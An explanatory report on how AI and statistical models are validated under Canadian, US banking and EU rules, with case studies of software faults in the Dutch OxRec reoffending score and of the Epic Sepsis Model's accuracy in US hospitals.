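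*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises the ingredients of the 2011 version as competence, incentive and influence. The new definition replaces incentive with independence. An independent reviewer has less reason to hide a fault, but no particular reason to spend another week looking for one. The old guidance addressed this by suggesting that validators' pay be linked to the quality of their validations and how critical and unbiased their reviews were, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies dropped that suggestion, along with the expectation that banks would review every model at least once a year.

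The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the validators' place in the organisation. Banks may also hire outside validators. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* advises that such arrangements are defensible if the validators have the expertise and authority to challenge the developers.

Some reviewers now use AI themselves. Language-model agents can read a bank's submission, run tests and draft findings, but their contribution is easy to overestimate. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that comparing an agent with manual validation credits the agent with improvements that come from digitizing the evidence and automating fixed tests. The agent may also get credit for repeating a discrepancy that one of those tests already found. Canadian reviewers must disclose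 and describe any use of generative AI in their review. US banks decide their own controls on such tools.

In the EU, the provider of most listed high-risk systems carries out the assessment alone, through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements of the AI Act, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. A company selling a credit score, a reoffending score or software for ranking emergency calls can use this procedure.

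Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only listed use that can require a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Their providers may choose internal control instead if they fully apply official European standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements. High-risk products follow the procedure in their own safety law, so software that doctors use to detect a disease will usually go to an outside body if it qualifies as a medical device.

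According to the Act's preamble, the EU's lawmakers chose self-assessment because professional certifiers had limited experience in this field, not because lawmakers thought providers were better judges. The preamble presents the arrangement as suitable at least for an initial phase, and the European Commission can later move other listed uses to outside assessment.

### What they have to examine

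Several items in the Canadian guide concern robustness, security and safety:

- To check the security safeguards, the reviewer verifies that the department has completed a security assessment and obtained an authority to operate.
- For security risks from suppliers, the reviewer confirms that the department has a report from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and a plan for dealing with what it found.
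- The reviewer judges whether the model suits its intended use, with access to it where possible. Performance can change over time and differ between groups of clients.
- The department shows evidence that it tested whether the system works, is robust and can handle the expected volume of cases.
- For systems at levels 3 and 4, the department's file should include contingency plans and a strategy for keeping the service running if the technology fails.
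- The reviewer confirms that the department has considered the risks and has a process for managing them after launch.

Much of this is confirming that another document exists. That is useful, because a missing security assessment is a serious finding and easy to spot. But the guide sets no minimum for robustness and lists no types of attack. A department could supply every document without having tested its model against poisoned records or manipulated inputs, and a reviewer who kept to the listed items might not ask whether it had. The Dutch national auditors' framework is more specific about IT general controls, such as who can change the software or access its data.

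Under SR 26-2, validation has three parts. The first is conceptual soundness, meaning whether the data, assumptions and method suit the purpose. Suppose a bank uses its past loans to build a model that predicts default. The bank has no repayment records for the people it rejected, who were probably riskier, so the model has little basis for estimating the risk of lending to similar people now. A validator can see this from the design before the bank makes any new loans. If a model is too complex to judge from its theory, the validator can compare it with other models or use methods that show which inputs drive its output.

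The second part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gives 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 2%, so the bank expects 200 defaults, but 260 occur. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would typically move the total by about 14, so an excess of 60 would be very unlikely. But a recession makes many people default at once, so the excess could reflect a bad year instead of a bad model. The validator can check which borrowers account for the excess. If 50 of the extra 60 defaults are among self-employed borrowers, the most likely fault is in how the model treats their income.

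A bank that skips either the design review or the outcomes analysis can miss a large error. Outcomes analysis would not have found the problem with the rejected applicants, because they had no loans to default on. A reviewer who only read the design might never have suspected a problem with the self-employed borrowers.

The third part is ongoing monitoring, in which the bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when its products, customers or markets change. Defaults can take a year or more to appear, but the bank can watch the model's inputs in the meantime. If a new phone app doubles the share of applicants under 25, for example, the bank has a reason to re-examine the model before any of them misses a payment. SR 26-2 also advises banks to consider their models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumption and go wrong at the same time.

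Models from vendors are harder to check because the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. Under the 2011 guidance, as Sullivan & Cromwell describe it, banks had to get evidence from the vendor about how the model was developed and keep contingency plans for losing the product. The 2026 text does not explicitly require contingency plans. Banks should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and monitor its results on their own customers. Even if the model's workings are secret, a bank can run its past applicants through it and compare the scores with the actual outcomes. The bank should first ask whether the vendor trained the model on data about any of those applicants, perhaps obtained through a credit bureau, because that would make the model look more accurate than it is.

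SR 26-2 treats robustness thoroughly but does not discuss attacks on models, which banks have to cover through their cybersecurity work. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a validator who follows it closely will notice that a model costs the bank money. The validator may have less reason to notice that a model wrongly refuses good borrowers in a town where the bank has few customers to lose.

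Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses attacks more explicitly than the Canadian or US rules do. A high-risk system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from its interaction with people or other systems, and the provider may use back-up systems to make it so. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned data, tampered components, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

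A separate rule requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. For example, a model might send police patrols to one district, where the patrols make more arrests, and then learn from those arrests as if they confirmed that the district needed the patrols.

The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be. The provider must state the relevant accuracy measures in the instructions for use, but choosing them takes judgement. For example, a provider could state an AUROC and leave out calibration. Technical standards can supply some of the missing detail, but no general standard can settle how many missed cases are acceptable on a particular ward.

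Research projects face lighter demands, at an earlier stage. The ALTAI list, the Commission expert group's voluntary self-assessment, has questions about how exposed a system is to attack, how long it will receive security updates, what happens when its confidence is low, whether others can reproduce its results, and whether independent parties could audit it. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, who plan to use or develop AI must show in the proposal that it will be technically robust. They have to explain how it will be accurate and reproducible, and how it will deal with failures in proportion to the risk. Outside experts assess this when they judge the proposal. Often no finished system exists at that stage, so the experts can judge the method and the validation plan, but not whether the system works. A funded project therefore needs a further review before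 anybody relies on its output.

### What the public sees, and what a bad finding leads to

In Canada, reviewers separate major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. Their report lists their names and the version of the model, along with their view on whether the impact level is right. Level 4 systems must have at least two independent reports. The department writes a response, and an assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme, considers the review and the response before the system starts.

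The reviewer cannot block the launch. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, and the guide only encourages it to publish those reasons. The department must publish the review, but to protect security, privacy or intellectual property it can substitute a plain-language summary, which it writes in consultation with the reviewer. In that case, the department under review decides much of what the public learns. A reviewer who expects this could use the contract to specify who approves the summary's wording on major issues.

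US banks publish nothing under SR 26-2. Poor validation results may lead a bank to recalibrate a model, limit its use or rebuild it. A bank with an urgent need may start using a model before validation is finished if it tells the people concerned about the limitations and adds suitable controls.

Ignoring the guidance will not by itself bring a bank supervisory criticism, but the agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The change was partly a reaction to how examiners and banks had used the old text. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that they applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. But supervisors who have to wait for an unsafe practice will tend to intervene too late. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that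 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing the growing risks from AI, has asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

The EU has the strongest penalties. A provider may not sell a high-risk system that fails the requirements, and a notified body can refuse a certificate. National authorities can order corrections or take a system off the market. For most breaches of a provider's duties, they can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Most providers of listed systems must also enter them in an EU database, usually with the instructions for use, which include accuracy figures. Entries for policing and migration go into a section the public can't see.

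The provider carries out the assessment itself. If its staff find a fault before launch and play it down, no outsider will have seen their work, and the authorities may learn of the fault only after a complaint or an accident. Large fines encourage the provider to be careful, but how much depends on how likely it is that someone will check.

### Independence against inside knowledge

There are good reasons to let insiders do the review. A bank's own validators might know, for example, that a data field changed meaning in 2019, which branch enters incomes carefully or carelessly, and why the developers abandoned an earlier version. An outsider with two months and a set of documents may learn none of this. Insiders are also still there a year later, when the system's performance starts to slip.

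But outside reviewers can add more than a second internal team, even if they know less, because they miss different faults. Suppose a system has 100 faults. A good internal team misses 30 of them, and an outside team working alone would miss 40. If the outsiders are as likely to find a fault the insiders missed as any other, they would find 18 of the remaining 30, leaving 12. A second internal team as good as the first, but with exactly the same assumptions, would find none of the 30.

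Outside reviewers who read only the department's own documents adopt many of its assumptions, which would raise the number of faults left from 12 back towards 30. This is a weakness of the Canadian system, which treats access to the model as desirable but does not guarantee it. The guide partly makes up for this by telling departments to volunteer known weaknesses and let reviewers talk to the developers. Insiders who are willing can share most of what they know with an outsider this way, but it is much harder to give an insider an outsider's freedom to delay a launch.

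Carlini, Tramèr and their colleagues broke security defences as outsiders, which also supports using outside reviewers. But they were specialists who could study how each defence worked, so their success is little evidence that a hurried review by a generalist would work.

Reviewers from outside the organisation can also lack independence. According to the opinion article in American Banker, the energy company Enron had a risk committee and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had quality controls. Andersen was a separate firm, but Enron was a valuable client. A Canadian expert who hopes for another contract from the same department has a milder conflict of interest of the same kind.

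The case for an outside reviewer also depends on whom a mistake harms. A bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money, so it has a reason to want honest validators, even if a manager whose bonus is at stake does not. The case is strongest when a public body wrongly refuses a benefit or a company sells a court a poor reoffending score, because most of the harm then falls on people who had no part in choosing the system. Canada requires an outside reviewer for such a benefits system at level 2 or higher, while the EU lets the company that sells the reoffending score assess it without one.

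## A reoffending risk score in the Netherlands: checking the code and the data behind a model

Dutch probation staff write reports advising prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders, and for each report they fill in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. It takes 13 facts about a person, such as age, earlier violence, income and drug use, and returns the probability of reoffending within one or two years, with a label of low, medium or high. The three organisations that make up the probation service used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), or "Risky use of algorithms", the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found that the service had never applied the model correctly since introducing it in 2018.

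OxRec's developers at Oxford had published every weight in the model and tested it on 15,401 Dutch people before the launch. A reviewer who worked only from documents, as the Canadian guide allows, could easily have approved it.

### What the inspectors looked at

The inspectors worked from January to October 2025. They listed the service's seven algorithms and chose four for closer study, all of which predict reoffending. Staff have to use them, and the results reach the courtroom.

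The reviewers read the scientific papers, policies and training material, and asked for figures on how often staff agreed with the scores. They interviewed directors, privacy officers, IT staff and five probation officers, as well as outsiders such as the Dutch data protection authority. They also read the source code, its version history and the functional design document, which describes what the software should do.

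To check an implementation, a reviewer needs a reference that the programmers did not write. For OxRec, this was the formula its developers had published. The reviewer programs the formula independently, runs the same cases through both versions and traces every difference to a line of code. The inspectors could have found OxRec's largest fault with black-box access alone, but they needed the code to find its cause and the version history to find when it was introduced.

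### Three faults in the software

OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method that estimates how quickly an event tends to happen and how much each characteristic speeds it up or slows it down. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, give the Dutch formula that turns the total into a probability:

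risk = 1 − S^exp(m × total)

S is the probability that a person with a total of zero does not reoffend in the period, and m shrinks the total to fit Dutch data. Both depend on whether the person has been in prison. For any reoffending within two years, S is 0.4450 and m is 0.8604 for people who have been in prison, and S is 0.5612 and m is 0.7741 for everyone else.

The software swapped these two formulas. A person who is not detained and has a total of zero should get 1 − 0.5612, or 43.9%, which is a medium risk (30% to 50%). The software gave 55.5%, a high risk. For violent reoffending, the two formulas give closer results (21.9% and 18.3% at a total of zero), so the swap caused smaller errors.

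The second fault was that the software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them.

| Person | Formula the software used | Effect of the two faults | Effect if only the swap is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Prisoners' | Risk too high | Correct |
| Detained under six months | Prisoners' | None, because the faults cancel out | Risk too low |
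| Detained six months or more | Non-prisoners' | Risk too low | Correct |

The last column matters because 76% of the prisoners in the developers' Dutch data had served less than six months. Correcting only the swap would have introduced an error for most prisoners. The Ministry of Justice and Security told parliament in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that the probation service had repaired the swap in autumn 2025 and made "some" changes. It did not say whether these included a fix for the six-month fault. If they did not, the tool began to understate the risk of short-term prisoners that autumn. The inspectorate sensibly recommends checking the software again after every change.

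The third fault was a wrong number in the formula for any reoffending. Drug misuse should add 0.571 to the total, but the software added 0.512. In a Cox model, a difference in the total multiplies the rate of reoffending by its exponential, so in the original Swedish model the gap of 0.059 corresponds to a factor of exp(0.059), or about 1.06. The Dutch version first multiplies the total by 0.8604 or 0.7741, which reduces the factor to about 1.05.

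The factor applies to the rate rather than to the percentage that staff see. A drug user whose correct risk was 50% would have been given a score of about 48%. This fault affected many people, since 30% of the prisoners in the Dutch data used drugs, but it would have changed the label only for those just above a threshold. The swap could change a person's estimated risk by 12 percentage points.

### What the simulation measured

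To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each one, they calculated the risk twice, once with the published formulas and once the way the probation service's software did it, and compared the labels.

For any reoffending, the label was wrong in about 21% of combinations, too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%. The risk percentages were never exactly right, but the error was often too small to change the label. For any reoffending, underestimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points and overestimates by 6.2.

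A "correct" label here is the one the published model would have given, whether or not the prediction came true. In the 21%, the inspectors counted the effect of the three software faults and of two original model variables that the service had left out.

More importantly, the inspectors do not describe weighting the combinations by how often they occur. A 70-year-old woman with a long sentence for violence and a high income apparently counts as much as a young unemployed man on probation. The 21% therefore shows how far the faults could distort the tool, but it is a poor estimate of the share of people who got a wrong label, which could be higher or lower.

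Even the direction of the errors is in doubt. The inspectorate says that correct use would mostly have produced higher risks, but the swap lowered the risk only for people detained for six months or more. This group covers three of the model's four categories of sentence length, so it accounts for much of a list of all combinations, but it made up only about 22% of the prisoners in the developers' data. Those data contain about 1,960 such people and 6,329 who were not in prison. If the service's caseload had the same mix, the swap raised the risk of about three people for every one whose risk it lowered.

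In the political debate, a member of parliament asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the faults. Given these figures, it would be at least as reasonable to ask how many people faced stricter conditions than they should have.

In the English version of its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate wrote that the risk was wrong in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". It did not explain why this was higher than 21%. It may have rounded up, or it may have counted cases in which either of the two labels was wrong, which would give between 21% and 27%. In either case, the simulation counted combinations of answers, not recommendations.

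A better estimate seems possible. According to the inspectorate, the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, so it presumably still has the answers staff entered. Running those answers through the published formulas would show how many real people got the wrong label because of the software.

### Swedish weights for Dutch cases

The model would have problems even if its code were perfect. Its weights are based on data from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also uses it for people who have never been to prison and for suspects who have not been convicted.

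The developers tested the model on Dutch records from 2011 and 2012. Fazel and colleagues report that the original model predicted far too much reoffending, which the developers corrected by changing S and adding the multiplier m. The multiplier weakens the effect of every factor in the same proportion, so it cannot correct for differences between factors, for example if unemployment matters more in Rotterdam than in Malmö and age matters less.

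The inspectorate thinks the developers or the service should have re-estimated the weights from Dutch data. Fazel and colleagues considered this, but they found the predictions accurate enough on average after the simpler correction, and they wanted to validate a tool rather than build a new one. They had enough data to re-estimate the weights, since about 4,000 of the Dutch prisoners reoffended within two years and the usual minimum for building a model, which they cite, is ten such outcomes per variable. Re-estimating would have been a better choice for a tool to be used on tens of thousands of people a year, or at least a comparison worth publishing.

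The model also separated reoffenders from others less well in the Netherlands than in Sweden. The inspectorate gives an AUROC of 0.75 for Sweden, and the developers give 0.76. The AUROC for violent reoffending by Dutch prisoners was 0.68. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, found 0.71.

Other risk assessment tools often do worse than OxRec in the field. Fazel and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.55 for PCL-R, a well-known psychopathy checklist, among released prisoners in Belgium. But even an AUROC that is respectable for this kind of tool means many errors. Among Dutch prisoners to whom the recalibrated model gave a risk above 50%, four in ten did not reoffend within two years.

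### The same word with a different meaning

A weight is valid only for the definition that the developers used to estimate it. For 11 of OxRec's 13 variables, the Dutch definition differs from the Swedish one. In the original model, people count as employed if they do paid work for at least four hours a month. The Dutch service also counts volunteers and people who look after their children. These people get a weight estimated from people with paid jobs, although volunteering may relate to reoffending differently.

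For alcohol, the Swedish researchers used a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, while the Dutch test used a note in the probation file that the person drank a lot. The shares were almost the same, 22% and 21%, so a reviewer who compared only the totals could miss that the second measure includes heavy drinkers without a diagnosis.

The problem is clearer in the education data. The highest category included 6% of the Swedish prisoners and 42% of the Dutch ones, and Fazel and colleagues attribute such differences to the definitions. A reviewer can look for gaps like this in a few minutes. The next step would be to code a few hundred files under both definitions and count how many labels change.

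Fazel and colleagues think more precise definitions could make OxRec perform better in practice than it did in their test. That is possible, but each change to the definitions makes the test less informative about the tool staff use.

The two missing variables are migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The service left out migration background to avoid discriminating directly by ethnicity. The developers gave everybody 30.75% of its weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background, and did not re-estimate the other weights. This does no harm on average, since the recalibration absorbs any constant, but it changes the predictions for individuals. The weight for any reoffending is negative (−0.1275), so a migration background slightly lowered the predicted risk in Sweden. A Dutch prisoner with a migration background and a risk of 50% under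 the full formula would get about 53% without the variable.

The developers had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, so the tool treats everyone as free of it. Staff cannot record the illness even when they know that someone has psychosis, and the inspectorate concludes that the tool underestimates these people's risk. Fazel and colleagues mark the variable as dropped only from the formulas for violent reoffending, so the error may be limited to those formulas.

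Removing migration background left open whether the model discriminated. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both neighbourhood and income as likely substitutes for race or nationality, and allows them only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but such a small effect is also a good reason to remove it. The service never tested the model without neighbourhood and income.

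The government is less willing to drop these factors. In written answers to the lower house of parliament, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the state secretary for justice agreed that ignoring them could make predictions less realistic. The service will remove them only if it finds that they discriminate without justification.

The other three tools that the inspectors studied, all for male sex offenders, had no faults in their formulas. But only one of them, STATIC-99R, had a Dutch validation, which used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not test calibration. "High" risk also begins at 19.6% on STATIC-99R, but on OxRec it begins at 30% for violence and 50% for any offence. Staff see no percentage for STATIC-99R, so they could easily treat the two labels as equivalent.

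### Why the validation missed the software faults

Fazel and colleagues tested their formulas on old records in R, a statistics program, not in the probation service's software. Somebody then had to build the formulas into the service's own case system, and the validation could not detect mistakes made at that step. The results of an external validation apply to a working product only if the product calculates the same thing as the tested model.

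The service could have caught the first fault with a very small test. It could have entered one person who was detained and one who was not, calculated both risks from the paper and compared them with the software's results. Catching the second fault would have required another case with a short detention, and catching the third would have required a drug user. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to catch such errors. Comparing the code with the functional design, as in the Maltese code reviews, would have helped only if the design itself matched the paper.

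The developers, Fazel and colleagues, noted in their paper that a 50% threshold was not useful for people outside prison, because very few had a predicted risk above it. With the formulas swapped, anyone outside prison whose correct risk was about 40% or more got the label "high". Counting the "high" labels in this group and comparing the number with the paper would probably have shown that something was wrong.

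A later validation that measured only AUROC could also have missed the swap. Both formulas rise with the total, so the swap left the ranking of people outside prison unchanged. A calibration check would have shown that the predicted number of reoffenders in this group was well above the actual number. The service had no plans for periodic validation, and nobody there had overall responsibility for the algorithms.

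The people using the tool were also unlikely to notice, because they could not see the weights and often never learn whether a person they assessed has reoffended.

### What staff did with the score

The final judgement of staff matched OxRec's label in 78% of cases and differed from it in more than 9,000 cases a year, so staff did not always copy it. But the inspectorate could not tell what they would have concluded without the score. Staff and the tool both rely on criminal history, among other things, and would often agree even if neither influenced the other.

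Other evidence suggests that the score did influence officers. A training podcast told staff that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also discussed adjusting that judgement when the score was only a point or two from the next category. The software prompts for a final judgement immediately after showing the result, which risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Some of the five officers interviewed said they gave the score the same weight as their own view, or that it could decide a doubtful case. Some also said they still had to give full reasons and could certainly depart from it. The interviews can show that these habits exist, but five are too few to show how common they are.

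The software faults allow a better test, because the service could recalculate past scores and compare how often staff agreed with correct and wrong labels. Similar rates for people with similar files would be strong evidence of automation bias. A much lower rate for wrong labels would support the service's view that the score is only a "mirror" for professional judgement.

The inspectors did not study the tools' scientific quality or how the faults affected actual advice or court decisions. They also report no test of who could alter the code or the stored answers. They found 97 published judgments that refer to OxRec, all of which cite its prediction of any reoffending, the one with more errors.

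### Whether OxRec is AI

The probation service told the inspectors that OxRec was not AI, because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate replied that the EU's AI Act does not require an AI system to keep learning. The system must infer how to produce its output, and in the inspectorate's view OxRec meets this requirement because a machine derived its weights from data on prisoners whose later offences were known. The inspectorate therefore classes OxRec as a high-risk system, with most duties applying from August 2030 because the tool is already in use.

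*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) finds the inspectorate's position defensible but less certain than the inspectorate makes it sound. In a Cox regression, people choose the variables and the structure, and the computer estimates only the weights, so a court could decide that this is ordinary statistics. But the same is true of some methods that everyone calls machine learning, such as a common type of spam filter, and OxRec's purpose is to predict what individuals will do. The European Commission's guidelines lean towards a broad reading, but they are not binding, and the final decision rests with the EU's Court of Justice.

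The inspectorate also decided that the three sex-offence tools are not AI, since people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this unconvincing because those tools also rest on statistical research, and the exception for rules made by people seems to be meant for things like database filters. A broad definition could bring everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect a person's liberty.

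The classification makes the evidence about how staff use the score more important, because the Act bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling a person. The inspectorate considers OxRec lawful in this respect because staff also use other information to form their own judgement. That defence weakens the more staff simply adopt the score. The classification changes little for a technical reviewer, since the formulas were swapped whether or not OxRec is AI, and Canada's directive would cover such a tool either way.

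### The pause

The inspectorate warned the service's board in July 2025. It wrote in its report that it was logical to repair the faults quickly or suspend the tool, but that it had not studied the effects of a suspension. The service expected a suspension to be very harmful to its work. It kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, the service would have used the tool about 25,000 more times after the warning, including some uses after the swap was repaired.

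In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), the state secretary defended the delay, saying that staff needed new working arrangements first and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible. This explains why the service could not switch the tool off immediately, but it is a weaker reason for continuing to put scores with a known fault into reports for judges, at least without a warning.

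The government regrets the errors, and the service has accepted all the recommendations. But the ministry says that nobody can now establish whether the faults led to different advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed. That is true of any single case, but the service could still count the wrong labels and identify the people whose labels were furthest off. The state secretary also told parliament that there were no known cases of people who demonstrably got a heavier sentence because of the scores, which is weak reassurance because nobody has looked for such cases.

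The probation service says on its page in the government's algorithm register, *Netherlands probation service*, that the decision always rests with the professional. Officials wrote in an internal note to the state secretary, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

During the pause, staff assess the risk without OxRec, and a colleague may check the result. The service could record these unaided judgements and compare them with reoffending two years later. This would show whether courts are now getting worse advice than before, as the training podcast's view of unaided judgement implies, or whether the service was wrong to spend years teaching staff to trust a faulty calculation over their own judgement.

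The service wants to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. In March 2026 the state secretary expected to update parliament on progress that autumn.

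## A sepsis warning model in US hospitals: checking accuracy where the model is used

OxRec gave wrong results because its software did not match the published formula. A model can also perform badly when its software works as intended, because patients differ between hospitals. A well-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which runs inside the electronic record systems that Epic Systems supplies to many US hospitals. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, a warning appears, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics.

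Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and it was adopted by hundreds of hospitals, which had good reason to want such a tool. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. The model was also convenient because its warnings appeared in the workspace clinicians already used, a point Epic's representative stressed in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

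Epic had tested the model at three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Many hospitals seem to have relied on figures like these. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly start using sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

### How version 1 learned from doctors' decisions

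In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of version 1 on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. The AUROC was 0.63. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that at a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed two thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

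Part of the gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis. The company identified cases from billing codes, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis.

Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The score rises at 12:15 because of that order, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 13:00. If a test counts every score before 13:00, this one counts as a warning 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

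Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this could matter by changing the cut-off time for the scores they counted across 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. They defined the "first sign of treatment" as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to judge how serious an infection is.

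| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, treatment or testing began before the patient met the criteria, so a warning would be most useful in the situation shown in the last row, where the model did no better than chance.

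Leakage probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, so more than half of the Epic model's loss may come from earlier prediction being harder. A reviewer can repeat this test for any model whose inputs include staff decisions by moving the cut-off to before those decisions and measuring how much the AUROC falls, both for that model and for a comparison model that does not use those inputs.

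Epic objected that the 2021 study had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms for ward staff. That is a fair reply to the complaint about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more sepsis cases and could not have changed the AUROC.

The company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers seem to have presented the same result as a failure. They reported that the model caught sepsis that clinicians missed in only 7% of sepsis cases, and 183 is about 7% of those cases. Both descriptions are accurate. At that threshold, the model flagged about 6,900 patients, or 38 for each of the 183. Whether checking that many patients is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and how much earlier treatment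 helps the 183.

### Version 1 in other hospitals

The model also had problems outside Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two emergency departments in Houston whose patients were mostly low-income and Hispanic or Black. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

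Distribution shift can be large even between hospitals in the same network. At nine such hospitals, the AUROC of version 1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

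*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from these nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below Epic's range. Epic's figures were also higher than those from outside tests for its end-of-life index (0.89 against 0.76) and its prediction of missed appointments (0.77 against 0.62). For its general deterioration index, the two figures were nearly the same (0.80 and 0.79), so a reviewer cannot correct vendors' figures by subtracting a fixed amount from each.

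The pooled estimate of 0.65 probably includes some patients twice, because the two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital. It is also a poor guide to any one hospital, because nearly all the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than chance. All three sepsis studies tested version 1, so the estimate does not measure the performance of the model that Epic now recommends. It still matters to many hospitals, because more than 100 organisations were using version 1 in August 2025.

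### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different method that combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires signs of infection and of failing organs. Epic said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) that doctors from leading health organisations had helped it choose this definition.

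Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (visits or stays) at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory in Georgia, and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model and were using its alerts. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis at each one.

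| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

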